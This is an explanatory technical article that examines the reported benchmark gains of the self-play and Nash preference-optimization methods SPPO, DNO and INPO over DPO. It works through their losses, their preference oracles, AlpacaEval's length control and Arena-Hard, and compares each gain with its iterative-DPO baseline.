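# What benchmark gains of self-play and Nash preference optimization over DPO show

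## Preferences, DPO, the preference game and the two benchmarks

Preference optimization is a late stage in the training of a language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, have a person or another model mark the better one, and adjust the model being trained to make the preferred answers more likely. Rafailov and colleagues proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a way to do this without first building a separate scoring model. A later family of methods, which includes Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), treats the task as a game between two language models, each trying to give the answer that wins the comparison. Their papers report higher win rates than DPO's on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, where another language model picks the better answer.

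### From two answers to the DPO loss

Two answers to the prompt "How do I tell my landlord that I am moving out?" might be y, a finished letter, and y', a list of legal points to check. If two people in three pick the letter, the preference probability P(y ≻ y' | x), the chance that y beats y' given the prompt x, is two thirds. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, call the source of these verdicts during training the preference oracle, whether it is a human annotator or a language model. For each comparison, the oracle returns 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, and the preference probability is the average of those verdicts.

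Most training methods add an assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a score r(x, y), and the preference probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.69 gives two thirds, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by modeling one decision maker who perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the logistic formula follows exactly. In practice, developers apply it to verdicts pooled from many people, where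 it gives the same two thirds whether everyone hesitates or a third of the people firmly disagree.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit the scores to the recorded verdicts. They then train the language model to maximize the scores of its answers minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model π₀, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

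DPO merges the two steps. The penalised problem has a known solution: the best policy π (a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers) gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Turn that around and the score equals β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only a difference of two scores for one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the two language models:

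DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training, and β again sets how strongly π is kept close to the reference. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the chosen answer twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. Wu and colleagues raise this as one of their objections to the loss.

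Offline DPO applies this loss to a fixed dataset. Iterative DPO applies it in rounds, each time sampling new answers from the current model and having the oracle compare them. This difference matters for any claim about self-play because iterative DPO already trains a model on its own answers.

### When no score fits

A third answer to the landlord prompt could be a short, friendly text message. We'll call the letter A, the legal list B and the message C. Three tenants act as annotators. One ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B two to one, B beats C two to one, and C beats A two to one. To match the first two results, the Bradley-Terry model would need r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), which imply r(A) > r(C), but the third result requires r(C) > r(A). When fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons, the model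 gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% win rate in every pair, although the majority's choice gets 67% of the votes in each.

Such preferences are intransitive. Each tenant here has consistent preferences, and the cycle comes from pooling them. But Wu and colleagues also cite experiments by Tversky (1969) in which individuals themselves made inconsistent choices.

A general preference function assigns a probability P(y ≻ y' | x) to each pair of answers without needing the score. The only condition is that the probabilities of y beating y' and of y' beating y add up to one. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extends this function from answers to policies. It defines P(π ≻ π') as the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) over prompts, with y drawn from π and y' from π'.

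That average is the payoff of the preference game. Two players each choose a policy; one receives P(π ≻ π') and the other receives the remainder, so the payoffs always sum to one and the game is constant-sum. A Nash policy is one that maximises its worst-case payoff:

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

Any policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. Because the game is symmetric, both players can adopt the same Nash policy, so the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. This policy is called the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner in older work on voting and bandit problems.

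In the tenants' case, a policy that always writes the letter loses two to one against a policy that always writes the text message, and every other fixed choice loses to another in a similar way. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any policy. Such a mixture is normal for language models because they sample their answers.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in pairwise comparison. If one exists, always giving it is a Nash policy, and it is the only Nash policy if every win is strict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the highest-scoring response (ties aside) is always a Condorcet winner, so without a KL penalty, solving the game and maximising the score give the same policy.

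The Nash policy and the policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry score can differ even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose answer A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 90 to 10. A is the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy gives A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks answers by their total wins, which puts B first because it beats C so often. The score-maximising policy would then give B.

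The guarantee of winning half the comparisons has two qualifications. First, in a common version of the game, set out in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each player's payoff is reduced by a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The guarantee then covers the payoff after penalties, so a rival that has moved further from the reference may win more than half the comparisons if penalties are ignored. Second, in every version, a Nash policy depends on the preference function, so a different oracle yields a different policy. Nobody can compute a Nash policy exactly for a language model, so SPPO, DNO and INPO approximate it over several rounds of training, largely on comparisons among the model's own answers.

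### AlpacaEval 2.0 and the length adjustment

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, is by default both the source of the reference answers and the judge that compares them with the tested model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the mean of these probabilities times 100, so a score of 50 means that GPT-4 Turbo, on average, rates the tested model's answers as equal to its own.

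Raw win rates are easy to inflate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. Telling Claude 2.1 to be verbose raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%.

Their remedy, the length-controlled (LC) win rate, is a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. With the reference model held fixed it reads:

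chance of winning = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ )

The term θ is the tested model's general strength against the reference. The length difference between the two answers is d, and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The coefficient φ measures how much extra length helps this particular model. Each instruction has a difficulty γ for the reference model, and ψ measures how strongly the tested model's results vary with it. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties once, using all models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model doesn't change existing scores. To get the LC win rate, they set d to zero, recompute the chance of winning on each instruction and take the average.

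The LC figure is thus a prediction of what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been the same length. GPT-4 Turbo's LC score varies only between 41.9 and 51.6 across the concise and verbose instructions. The adjustment can change rankings drastically. On the March 2024 leaderboard, a DPO-trained Mistral model from the company Snorkel had a raw win rate of 34.9, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 15.8. Snorkel submitted the best of 16 sampled answers, and its answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. After the adjustment, Snorkel's model had 30.0 and GPT-4 had 30.2.

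The regression can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues truncated nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7, but without a penalty on large values of φ, the regression attributed the losses to length and gave an adjusted win rate of 25.9. The official version includes this penalty, which lowered the result to 12.2. The adjustment also corrects only for length, not for the judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists or for its own style.

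### Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced the first version, v0.1, in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* on 19 April 2024. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) explain how they selected the prompts. They began with 200,000, removed duplicates, non-English text and multi-turn conversations, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. After discarding low-scoring prompts and topics, Li and colleagues drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. The resulting 500 prompts lean heavily towards technical problem-solving,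 so the benchmark covers different uses from AlpacaEval, whose requests are simpler.

The reference model in v0.1 is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the default judge is GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, the judge writes its own solution, then rates the two answers on a five-step scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It does this twice, with the order swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. Li and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and convert each model's coefficient into a win rate against GPT-4-0314. Self-play methods drop the Bradley-Terry assumption, but every model here meets the same single opponent, so the fit does little more than change the scale. Resampling the judgments 100 times gives a 95% interval, which for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is about two points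 either side of 20.6.

Li and colleagues later added an optional style control, which extends the length adjustment to headers, bold type and lists. Instructing Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to be detailed raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with style control.

MT-Bench, an older test often reported alongside these two, uses a GPT-4-based judge to assess answers to 160 prompts. It does not separate strong models well. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 20 leading models from April 2024, only 22.6% of model pairs had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals on MT-Bench, compared with 87.4% on Arena-Hard and 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0.

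In 2026 AlpacaEval remains at version 2.0, and Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group that maintains it, still recommends a GPT-4 Turbo judge as the default. In September 2026 the evaluation toolkit EvalScope also listed the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo as its default judge. EvalScope does not support the LC win rate, so its AlpacaEval scores are raw win rates.

Arena-Hard has changed more. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, a summary of the project's code repository, version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, from the same group under a later name, dates the last data update to 1 May 2025. Scores on v2.0 cannot be compared with the v0.1 scores that SPPO's developers reported in 2024.

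It is unclear whether the leading laboratories still publish either score for their newest models. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* results page lists 16 models, including Alibaba's Qwen. Its description also lists a 98.6% correlation with human rankings for v2, but Li and colleagues measured that figure on the first version, with style control.

### The oracle and the judge

Language models can judge answers at two points in these experiments, and published accounts often call both sets of judgments "preferences". The preference oracle's judgments determine which answers the model learns to favour during training, and the evaluation judge's determine the benchmark score afterwards. Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, as the oracle for SPPO, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the result on AlpacaEval. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 as the oracle for DNO, so its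 oracle and judge were closely related models.

If the oracle and judge are unrelated, a higher win rate means the model has learned something from the oracle that carries over to the judge. If they are the same model or closely related models, part of the gain may come from learning the judge's preferences. The benchmark's maintainers have long known of this risk, and Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that GPT-4 and Claude, as judges, may favour models trained on their outputs.

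Judge models differ in which answers they prefer. Dubois and colleagues had three models compare the June 2023 GPT-4's AlpacaEval answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The June 2023 model's win rate was 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. Arena, the group behind Arena-Hard, compared individual verdicts and found that on some coding questions Claude 3 Opus chose the answer with the most teaching value while GPT-4 Turbo chose the most practical one, both of which are valid choices.

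The meaning of a self-play method's reported gain over DPO depends on the DPO baseline. That baseline may be offline or iterative, and it may or may not have had the same prompts, oracle and number of rounds as the self-play method. The benchmarks compare each method with GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4-0314 rather than with the other method, and the reported gain is the difference between their scores. If preferences are intransitive, the method that does better against the common opponent could still lose to the other head to head.

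The next questions are which model judged, in which version, with or without length control, and how closely that model is related to the oracle that labelled the training data.

A win rate averages one judge's verdicts over many prompts, so it doesn't show whether other people would have judged differently. Cai and colleagues distinguish two problems that the word "general" makes easy to confuse. General preferences need not follow a score, while heterogeneous preferences belong to parties who want different things, and someone has to strike a balance among them. SPPO, DNO and INPO address only general preferences. In the landlord example, a model that always writes the letter wins two thirds of its comparisons with the legal list, but the tenant who ranked the list first never gets it.

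## Find who labels the preferences: SPPO, DNO and INPO step by step

SPPO, DNO and INPO approximate the same procedure for solving a game. Their losses look different, but the methods differ more in their preference oracles. SPPO used PairRM, DNO used GPT-4 Turbo, and INPO's main run used a preference model with 8 billion parameters. DNO also trained on GPT-4 Turbo's own answers.

### The update behind all three

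The procedure is the multiplicative-weights update, which Freund and Schapire analysed for two-player games in 1999. Let πₜ be the policy in round t, and let P(y ≻ πₜ | x) be the probability that answer y beats a random answer from that policy. The next policy is

πₜ₊₁(y | x) = πₜ(y | x) · exp( η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x) ) / Z(x)

The step size η sets how strongly a high win rate raises an answer's probability, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one. In the next round, πₜ₊₁ becomes the opponent, so the model always plays against its own latest version.

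The formula has the same shape as the solution behind DPO. The win rate against the current policy replaces the Bradley-Terry score, the current policy replaces the fixed reference model, and η corresponds to 1/β.

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt equally often. The oracle prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 0.9, answer 1 to answer 3 with probability 0.8, and answer 2 to answer 3 with probability 0.6. Each answer ties with itself, at 0.5. The win rates against the policy are then:

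- answer 1: (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.733
- answer 2: (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.400
- answer 3: (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.367

With η = 1, Z is the mean of e^0.733, e^0.400 and e^0.367, which is 1.672, so log Z is 0.514. The update changes the probabilities of the three answers from 33.3% each to 41.5%, 29.7% and 28.8%.

Nobody can compute Z exactly for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. SPPO replaces log Z with a constant. DNO and INPO compare two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels, as in DPO.

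### SPPO fits each answer to its own win rate

Taking logarithms of the update gives log[πₜ₊₁(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)] = η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − log Z(x). Wu and colleagues treat this equation as a regression problem. They sample K answers from the current model, estimate each answer's win rate P̂ by comparing it with all K, and put η/2 in place of log Z. The result is a squared loss for each single answer:

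SPPO loss = ( log[π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)] − η · (P̂(y ≻ πₜ | x) − 1/2) )²

An answer that wins exactly half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. The probability should rise for answers that win more than half and fall for those that win less. DPO sets no such target for individual answers.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant in an appendix by working out log Z for two extreme kinds of preference. In the first, a coin toss settles in advance which answer of each pair always wins. As the number of sampled answers grows, every win rate approaches one half and log Z approaches η/2. In the second, the answers have a strict ranking and the higher one always wins, so log Z approaches log((e^η − 1)/η), which is about 0.54 for η = 1 and about 993 for η = 1,000. They chose η/2 because intransitive preferences are part of their motivation, and they suggest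 that developers could also tune the constant.

For the three answers above, the constant is close to the true log Z at η = 1 (0.5 against 0.514). If every answer hit its target exactly, the three probabilities would add up to 101.4%. But Wu and colleagues trained with η = 1,000. Z is then the mean of e^733, e^400 and e^367. The first term is far larger than the other two, so log Z is about 732, while the constant is 500. The coin-toss calculation does not help here either, because it requires far more than η samples, and the run had five per prompt.

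The gap does not change how the loss ranks the answers, because the constant shifts every target for a prompt by the same amount. Answer 1's target is 333 above answer 2's with either value. Wu and colleagues also relate their loss to the policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method, with the win rate as the reward and log Z / η as a baseline that developers subtract from it to reduce noise. Any constant baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged if the answers are random draws from the current policy. The run does not meet that condition, since Wu and colleagues trained only on the best and worst answer to each prompt.

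The gap means that the run's loss no longer targets the multiplicative-weights update. At η = 1,000, the exact update would give answer 1 almost all the probability. Its log ratio would be log 3, or 1.1, and those of the other two answers would be about −332 and −366. The SPPO loss instead has targets of +233, −100 and −133. Answer 1 cannot reach +233, because an answer that starts at one third can at most triple in probability. Wu and colleagues concede in their limitations that the constant reduces variance only when it is close to the true value. In this example, after division by η, the constant is 0.5 and the true value is 0.732.

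A real answer of several hundred words starts from a tiny probability, so it has more room to rise. The model probably moves only a small part of the way to its target, since it trains on each prompt once per round at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The targets therefore mainly set the direction in which each answer's probability moves. At the start of a round every log ratio is zero, so the first gradient step for an answer is proportional to P̂ − 1/2.

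Iterative DPO would turn the same three answers into one pair, with answer 1 as chosen and answer 3 as rejected, and drop answer 2. Its loss would be the same whether the oracle preferred answer 1 with probability 0.8 or 0.99. With SPPO, answer 1 should rise in proportion to 0.233 and answer 3 should fall in proportion to 0.133, and both numbers depend on how the answers did against answer 2.

### What PairRM did in the SPPO run

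Wu and colleagues trained two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts with answers from several models and ratings from GPT-4. They used only the prompts and split them into three parts, one for each round, following Snorkel's set-up for its iterative DPO model.

In each round they sampled five answers per prompt at temperature 1.0 and compared them with PairRM, a model built on the text encoder DeBERTa-V3. Given a prompt and two answers, PairRM outputs a number s(y, y'; x), which the logistic function turns into a preference probability. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the number for answers 1 and 3 would have to equal the number for 1 and 2 plus the number for 2 and 3. PairRM doesn't have this constraint, so it can represent cyclic preferences. The three answers above don't form a cycle, but they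 do break the Bradley-Terry rule, with 2.20 for answers 1 and 2, 0.41 for 2 and 3, and 1.39 for 1 and 3.

Wu and colleagues kept the answers with the highest and lowest average s, so that SPPO would train on two answers per prompt, as iterative DPO does. Average s and average win rate can rank answers differently. In the example, answers 2 and 3 tie for the lowest average s, −0.60, although their win rates are 0.400 and 0.367. The squared loss still uses the win rates against all five samples.

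Those extra comparisons seem to matter less than the derivation suggests. When Wu and colleagues estimated the win rates from the two kept answers alone, the Mistral model's final length-controlled score on AlpacaEval fell by only 0.3 points. The raw win rate fell by 2.8 points, and the answers were about 200 characters shorter.

Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to choose their training settings, keeping those with the highest average win rate, as judged by PairRM, on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. They tuned their own iterative DPO baseline the same way. They chose checkpoints by a fixed rule, starting each later round from the model that had made one pass through the previous round's prompts.

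Wu and colleagues stress that SPPO needed no answers or preferences from GPT-4 or another strong model. This is true of the SPPO run itself, but PairRM was trained on what they call "high-quality human-preference datasets", which they don't name. A reader who wants to rule out labels from a language model has to check PairRM's documentation.

### DNO in theory

Rosset and colleagues begin with the same update but train on pairs. For two answers y₁ and y₂, let

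Δ = β log[π(y₁ | x) / πₜ(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / πₜ(y₂ | x)]

This is the quantity inside the DPO loss, with the current policy πₜ as the reference. Rosset and colleagues use the letter η for the coefficient written here as β. If the new policy follows the multiplicative-weights update exactly, Δ equals r(y₁) − r(y₂), where r(y) is the answer's win rate against the current policy. They turn both sides into probabilities with the logistic function and train the model to match them:

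DNO loss = −w · log σ(Δ) − (1 − w) · log σ(−Δ), where w = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )

The weight w is a soft label. For answers 1 and 3 in the example, the win rates differ by 0.367, so w is 0.59. The loss is lowest when Δ is 0.367 and rises if Δ grows further. If w were 1, the second term would vanish, leaving the DPO loss, which keeps falling as Δ grows.

The target for Δ is the same wherever the two answers come from. The current policy can supply both, or a stronger model can supply one, so Rosset and colleagues can include a teacher's answers without leaving their framework. A poor choice of source still makes learning less efficient, because the pairs may cover the wrong kinds of answers.

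### DNO as Rosset and colleagues ran it

The theoretical algorithm needs exact win rates, which Rosset and colleagues consider unrealistic to obtain. Their practical version, DNO-Prct, produced all the DNO results in their paper. The model was Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning, and the main experiments again used UltraFeedback prompts in three parts. Each round went as follows:

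1. They sampled five answers per prompt from the current model and added one answer from GPT-4 Turbo, the gold response.
2. GPT-4 Turbo read all six answers side by side and scored each on a 6-point rubric that covered qualities such as correctness, expert knowledge and conciseness. A simple filter marked answers with heavy repetition as bad automatically.
3. They formed training pairs from these scores. The better answer needed a 5 or a 6, and the worse one had to score at least two points lower. A one-point margin was enough when the better answer came from the model in training.
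4. They mixed in pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before, so that the model would not slip back into old faults.
5. They trained for at most one pass over the new pairs with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference and β at 0.1 or 0.05.

If the gold response scores 6 and the model's own answers score 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the gold response and the two answers that scored 5 each beat the other three by a sufficient margin, which makes nine pairs. In the first round, the gold response was the better answer in about half of the new pairs.

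A pair from this procedure carries a hard label, equivalent to w = 1. Under the theory, however, w can't exceed σ(1), or 0.73, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 and so differ by at most 1. Rosset and colleagues raise this limit by multiplying both the win rates and β by a constant c. The target policy stays the same, because the exact update depends only on the win rate divided by β, but w becomes σ(c · [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]). For answers 1 and 3, c = 10 raises w from 0.59 to 0.975.

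In the error bound that Rosset and colleagues prove for one round of training, a larger c means that the model needs more samples for the same accuracy. The margin filter reduces the c they need. Bringing w up to 0.95 requires a c of about 8 when the win-rate difference is 0.367, but only about 3.3 when it is 0.9. The filter also helped in a separate test with offline DPO, where training on 42,000 large-margin pairs gave a higher AlpacaEval win rate than training on all 63,000 pairs.

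DNO's algorithm, as written, ranks answers by how often each one beats the others. In the experiments, GPT-4 Turbo instead gave each answer a single rubric score, so the preference pairs from one prompt cannot form a cycle. Rosset and colleagues regard these side-by-side scores as a "best-effort general preference model".

The DNO paper acknowledges the method's resemblance to DPO, stating that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the Nash equilibrium of any general preferences. It argues that the DNO framework is broader than iterative DPO because it also covers games with a KL penalty and other ways of sampling. That argument applies to the theoretical algorithm, but the evaluated model was trained with the DPO loss and differed from ordinary iterative DPO in its choice of pairs.

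Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reach the same reading after reimplementing DNO-Prct from its published description. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, using GPT-4o both as the oracle that scored answers and to write the gold responses. GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly, so they allowed the one-point margin only when a model's answer beat the gold response. In further runs, they used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or Mistral Large to score the answers, which shows that the procedure works with different oracles. They did not record which model wrote the gold responses for those runs, so the results cannot show that the whole procedure works without a proprietary model.

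### INPO learns win rates without computing them

INPO also relies on pairs, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, found a way to avoid estimating any win rate. They work with the KL-penalised version of the game, where τ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model π₀. The update then becomes

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ exp( P(y ≻ πₜ | x) / β ) · π₀(y | x)^(τ/β) · πₜ(y | x)^(1 − τ/β)

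where β, which they also call η, is the penalty for moving away from the current policy. In their experiments τ was a third of β. The exponents are therefore one third for the reference model and two thirds for the current one. Staying near the current policy keeps the rounds stable. Staying near the reference model makes it harder for the policy to exploit the oracle's mistakes.

For a pair of answers, Zhang and colleagues compare the new policy's log ratio with the same blend of the two older policies:

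h(y, y') = log[π(y) / π(y')] − (τ/β) · log[π₀(y) / π₀(y')] − (1 − τ/β) · log[πₜ(y) / πₜ(y')]

Under the exact update, h equals the difference between the two answers' win rates, divided by β. A direct squared loss would need those win rates. Zhang and colleagues replace the difference with a fixed number and let the oracle decide only which answer is y⁺ and which is y⁻:

INPO loss = ( h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2β) )²

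The three answers from before show why one verdict per pair is enough. Leaving aside the factor 1/β, the target is +1/2 if the verdict favors the first answer of a pair and −1/2 if it favors the second. Over many verdicts, the average target is the preference probability minus one half, which is 0.4 for answers 1 and 2, 0.1 for answers 2 and 3, and 0.3 for answers 1 and 3.

The model cannot match all three targets. Because h is always a difference between one quantity for y and the same quantity for y', the model effectively assigns one number to each answer. The difference between answers 1 and 3 must then equal the sum of the other two differences, but its target is 0.3 and the other two targets sum to 0.5. The least-squares fit gives 0.333, 0.033 and 0.367. These are exactly the differences between the win rates 0.733, 0.400 and 0.367, although the fit doesn't require calculating those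 win rates.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds in general if both answers are independent draws from the current policy. In their experiments, they instead sampled eight answers per prompt and ran a knockout tournament, matching winners with winners and losers with losers until one best and one worst answer remained. They then compared these two and trained on the pair only if the best answer won again. This takes 11 comparisons, against 28 for comparing every pair among the eight. Because the best and worst answers are not independent draws, the proof does not cover the training data. With β = 0.005, every such pair has the same target of 100, whether the win was narrow or overwhelming.

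Zhang and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and trained it for three rounds, with new prompts in each. They tried two oracles. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, and INPO's headline scores come from runs that used it. The other was a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose preferences cannot form cycles. Zhang and colleagues refer to a 2024 report by Dong and colleagues on the same training workflow for details of both oracles, so a reader would need that report to trace the labels behind them.

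The table sets the three methods, as their developers ran them, beside the iterative DPO baseline from the SPPO experiments.

| Method | Preference oracle | Answers from other models | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | None | Squared error between each answer's log ratio and its centred win rate times η |
| DNO-Prct | GPT-4 Turbo, scoring on a 6-point rubric | One GPT-4 Turbo answer per prompt | DPO loss with the current policy as reference |
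| INPO | An 8-billion-parameter preference model; a Bradley-Terry reward model in separate runs | None | Squared error between a pair's log-ratio difference and a fixed target |
| Iterative DPO, as run by Wu and colleagues | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | None | DPO loss |

### The average policy and the checkpoint

Wu and colleagues prove only that the average of SPPO's policies from round 1 to round T approaches a Nash policy. To use that average, a developer would keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each answer. The average's shortfall from the Nash guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, provided that every round solves its regression exactly and that η is also set in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the planned number of rounds.

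The tenants' cycle shows why the average matters. They prefer the letter to the list, the list to the message, and the message to the letter, each by two to one. Suppose a policy writes the letter half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The message has the highest win rate against this policy, 54%, so the update raises its share, mostly at the expense of the list. Later rounds raise the list's share, then the letter's again. The policy circles the even mixture, which is the Nash policy, and each exact update moves it slightly further away. With small enough steps, the average policy over many rounds still approaches the even mixture, but the latest policy does not.

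The SPPO run was far from the conditions in which the theorem is informative. The proof shows that the average policy's win rate against any rival is at least (1 − e^(−η)) / (2η), minus the rival's KL divergence from the starting model divided by ηT. With η = 1,000, the first term is 0.0005, so the average policy is guaranteed at most one win in 2,000. With η = 0.1, the first term rises to 0.476, but against a rival at a KL divergence of 100 from the starting model, bringing the second term down to 0.01 would take 100,000 rounds, compared with the three that Wu and colleagues ran.

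Rosset and colleagues also prove convergence for the average, but they call deploying that average unrealistic. They give two reasons to accept a single checkpoint. Developers can choose the best one on validation data, and each exact update gives a policy that beats its predecessor under the oracle's preferences. The second reason is weak when preferences are cyclic, because each policy in a series can beat the one before it and the series can still end where it began. Tsai and colleagues add that the guarantees do not carry over to DNO-Prct in any case, since it uses finite samples, model ratings, a margin filter and replayed pairs.

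Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger result for INPO, that the last policy itself approaches the Nash policy of the penalised game if β grows from round to round. In the experiments, they held β at 0.005. At that fixed value, their proof bounds the KL divergence from the Nash policy after each round by two thirds of its previous value plus an error term of at least 320,000, which is too large for the bound to be useful after three rounds.

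One SPPO experiment tests the Nash property more directly. Wu and colleagues had PairRM compare their models with each other, including some trained with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which applies a squared loss to the gap between two answers. A Nash policy under PairRM's preferences would win at least half its comparisons with any of them. In the third and final round, the IPO model beat the SPPO model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to IPO exploiting PairRM's bias towards long answers, and point to SPPO's better results with GPT-4 as the judge. But PairRM, bias included, was the oracle that defined SPPO's game, so a Nash policy of that game would also win at least half its comparisons with models that give longer answers.

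## Set each reported gain against its DPO baseline and its sampling error

SPPO's final Mistral-7B model has a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 28.53% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Wu and colleagues report a gain of more than 11 points over the model they started with. But SPPO's lead over iterative DPO is only 2.1 to 6.2 points, depending on who ran DPO and for how many rounds.

### SPPO against three DPO checkpoints

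PairRM was the preference oracle for every trained model in this table, and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Leads are in percentage points, and lengths in characters. SPPO itself scored 28.53% LC and 31.02% raw, with a length of 2,163 characters.

| Compared with | LC win rate | SPPO's LC lead | Raw win rate | SPPO's raw lead | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.11 | 11.42 | 14.72 | 16.30 | 1,676 |
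| Iterative DPO by Wu and colleagues, round 3 | 22.30 | 6.23 | 23.39 | 7.63 | 2,189 |
| The same run, round 2 | 24.23 | 4.30 | 24.46 | 6.56 | 2,028 |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO, after three rounds | 26.39 | 2.14 | 30.22 | 0.80 | 2,736 |

SPPO's 11.42-point gain combines the benefit of training on PairRM's preferences at all with the benefit of SPPO's loss. Snorkel's model, which had only the first benefit, gained 9.28 LC points over the same starting model, or 81% of SPPO's gain.

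The two iterative DPO runs used the same starting model, prompts and oracle, but Snorkel's model scored 4.09 LC points and 6.83 raw points higher than the other. That gap is larger than SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model, so the details of a DPO run can matter as much as the switch to SPPO.

Wu and colleagues' own DPO run also looks weak on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. It scored 7.09 after three rounds, below the starting model's 7.51, while Snorkel's model scored 7.58. On AlpacaEval, the run's score peaked in round 2 and fell in round 3. SPPO led by 0.98 LC points in round 1, when both methods started from the same model. The lead grew to 2.66 points in round 2 and 6.23 in round 3, and more than half of the round 3 increase came from DPO's decline.

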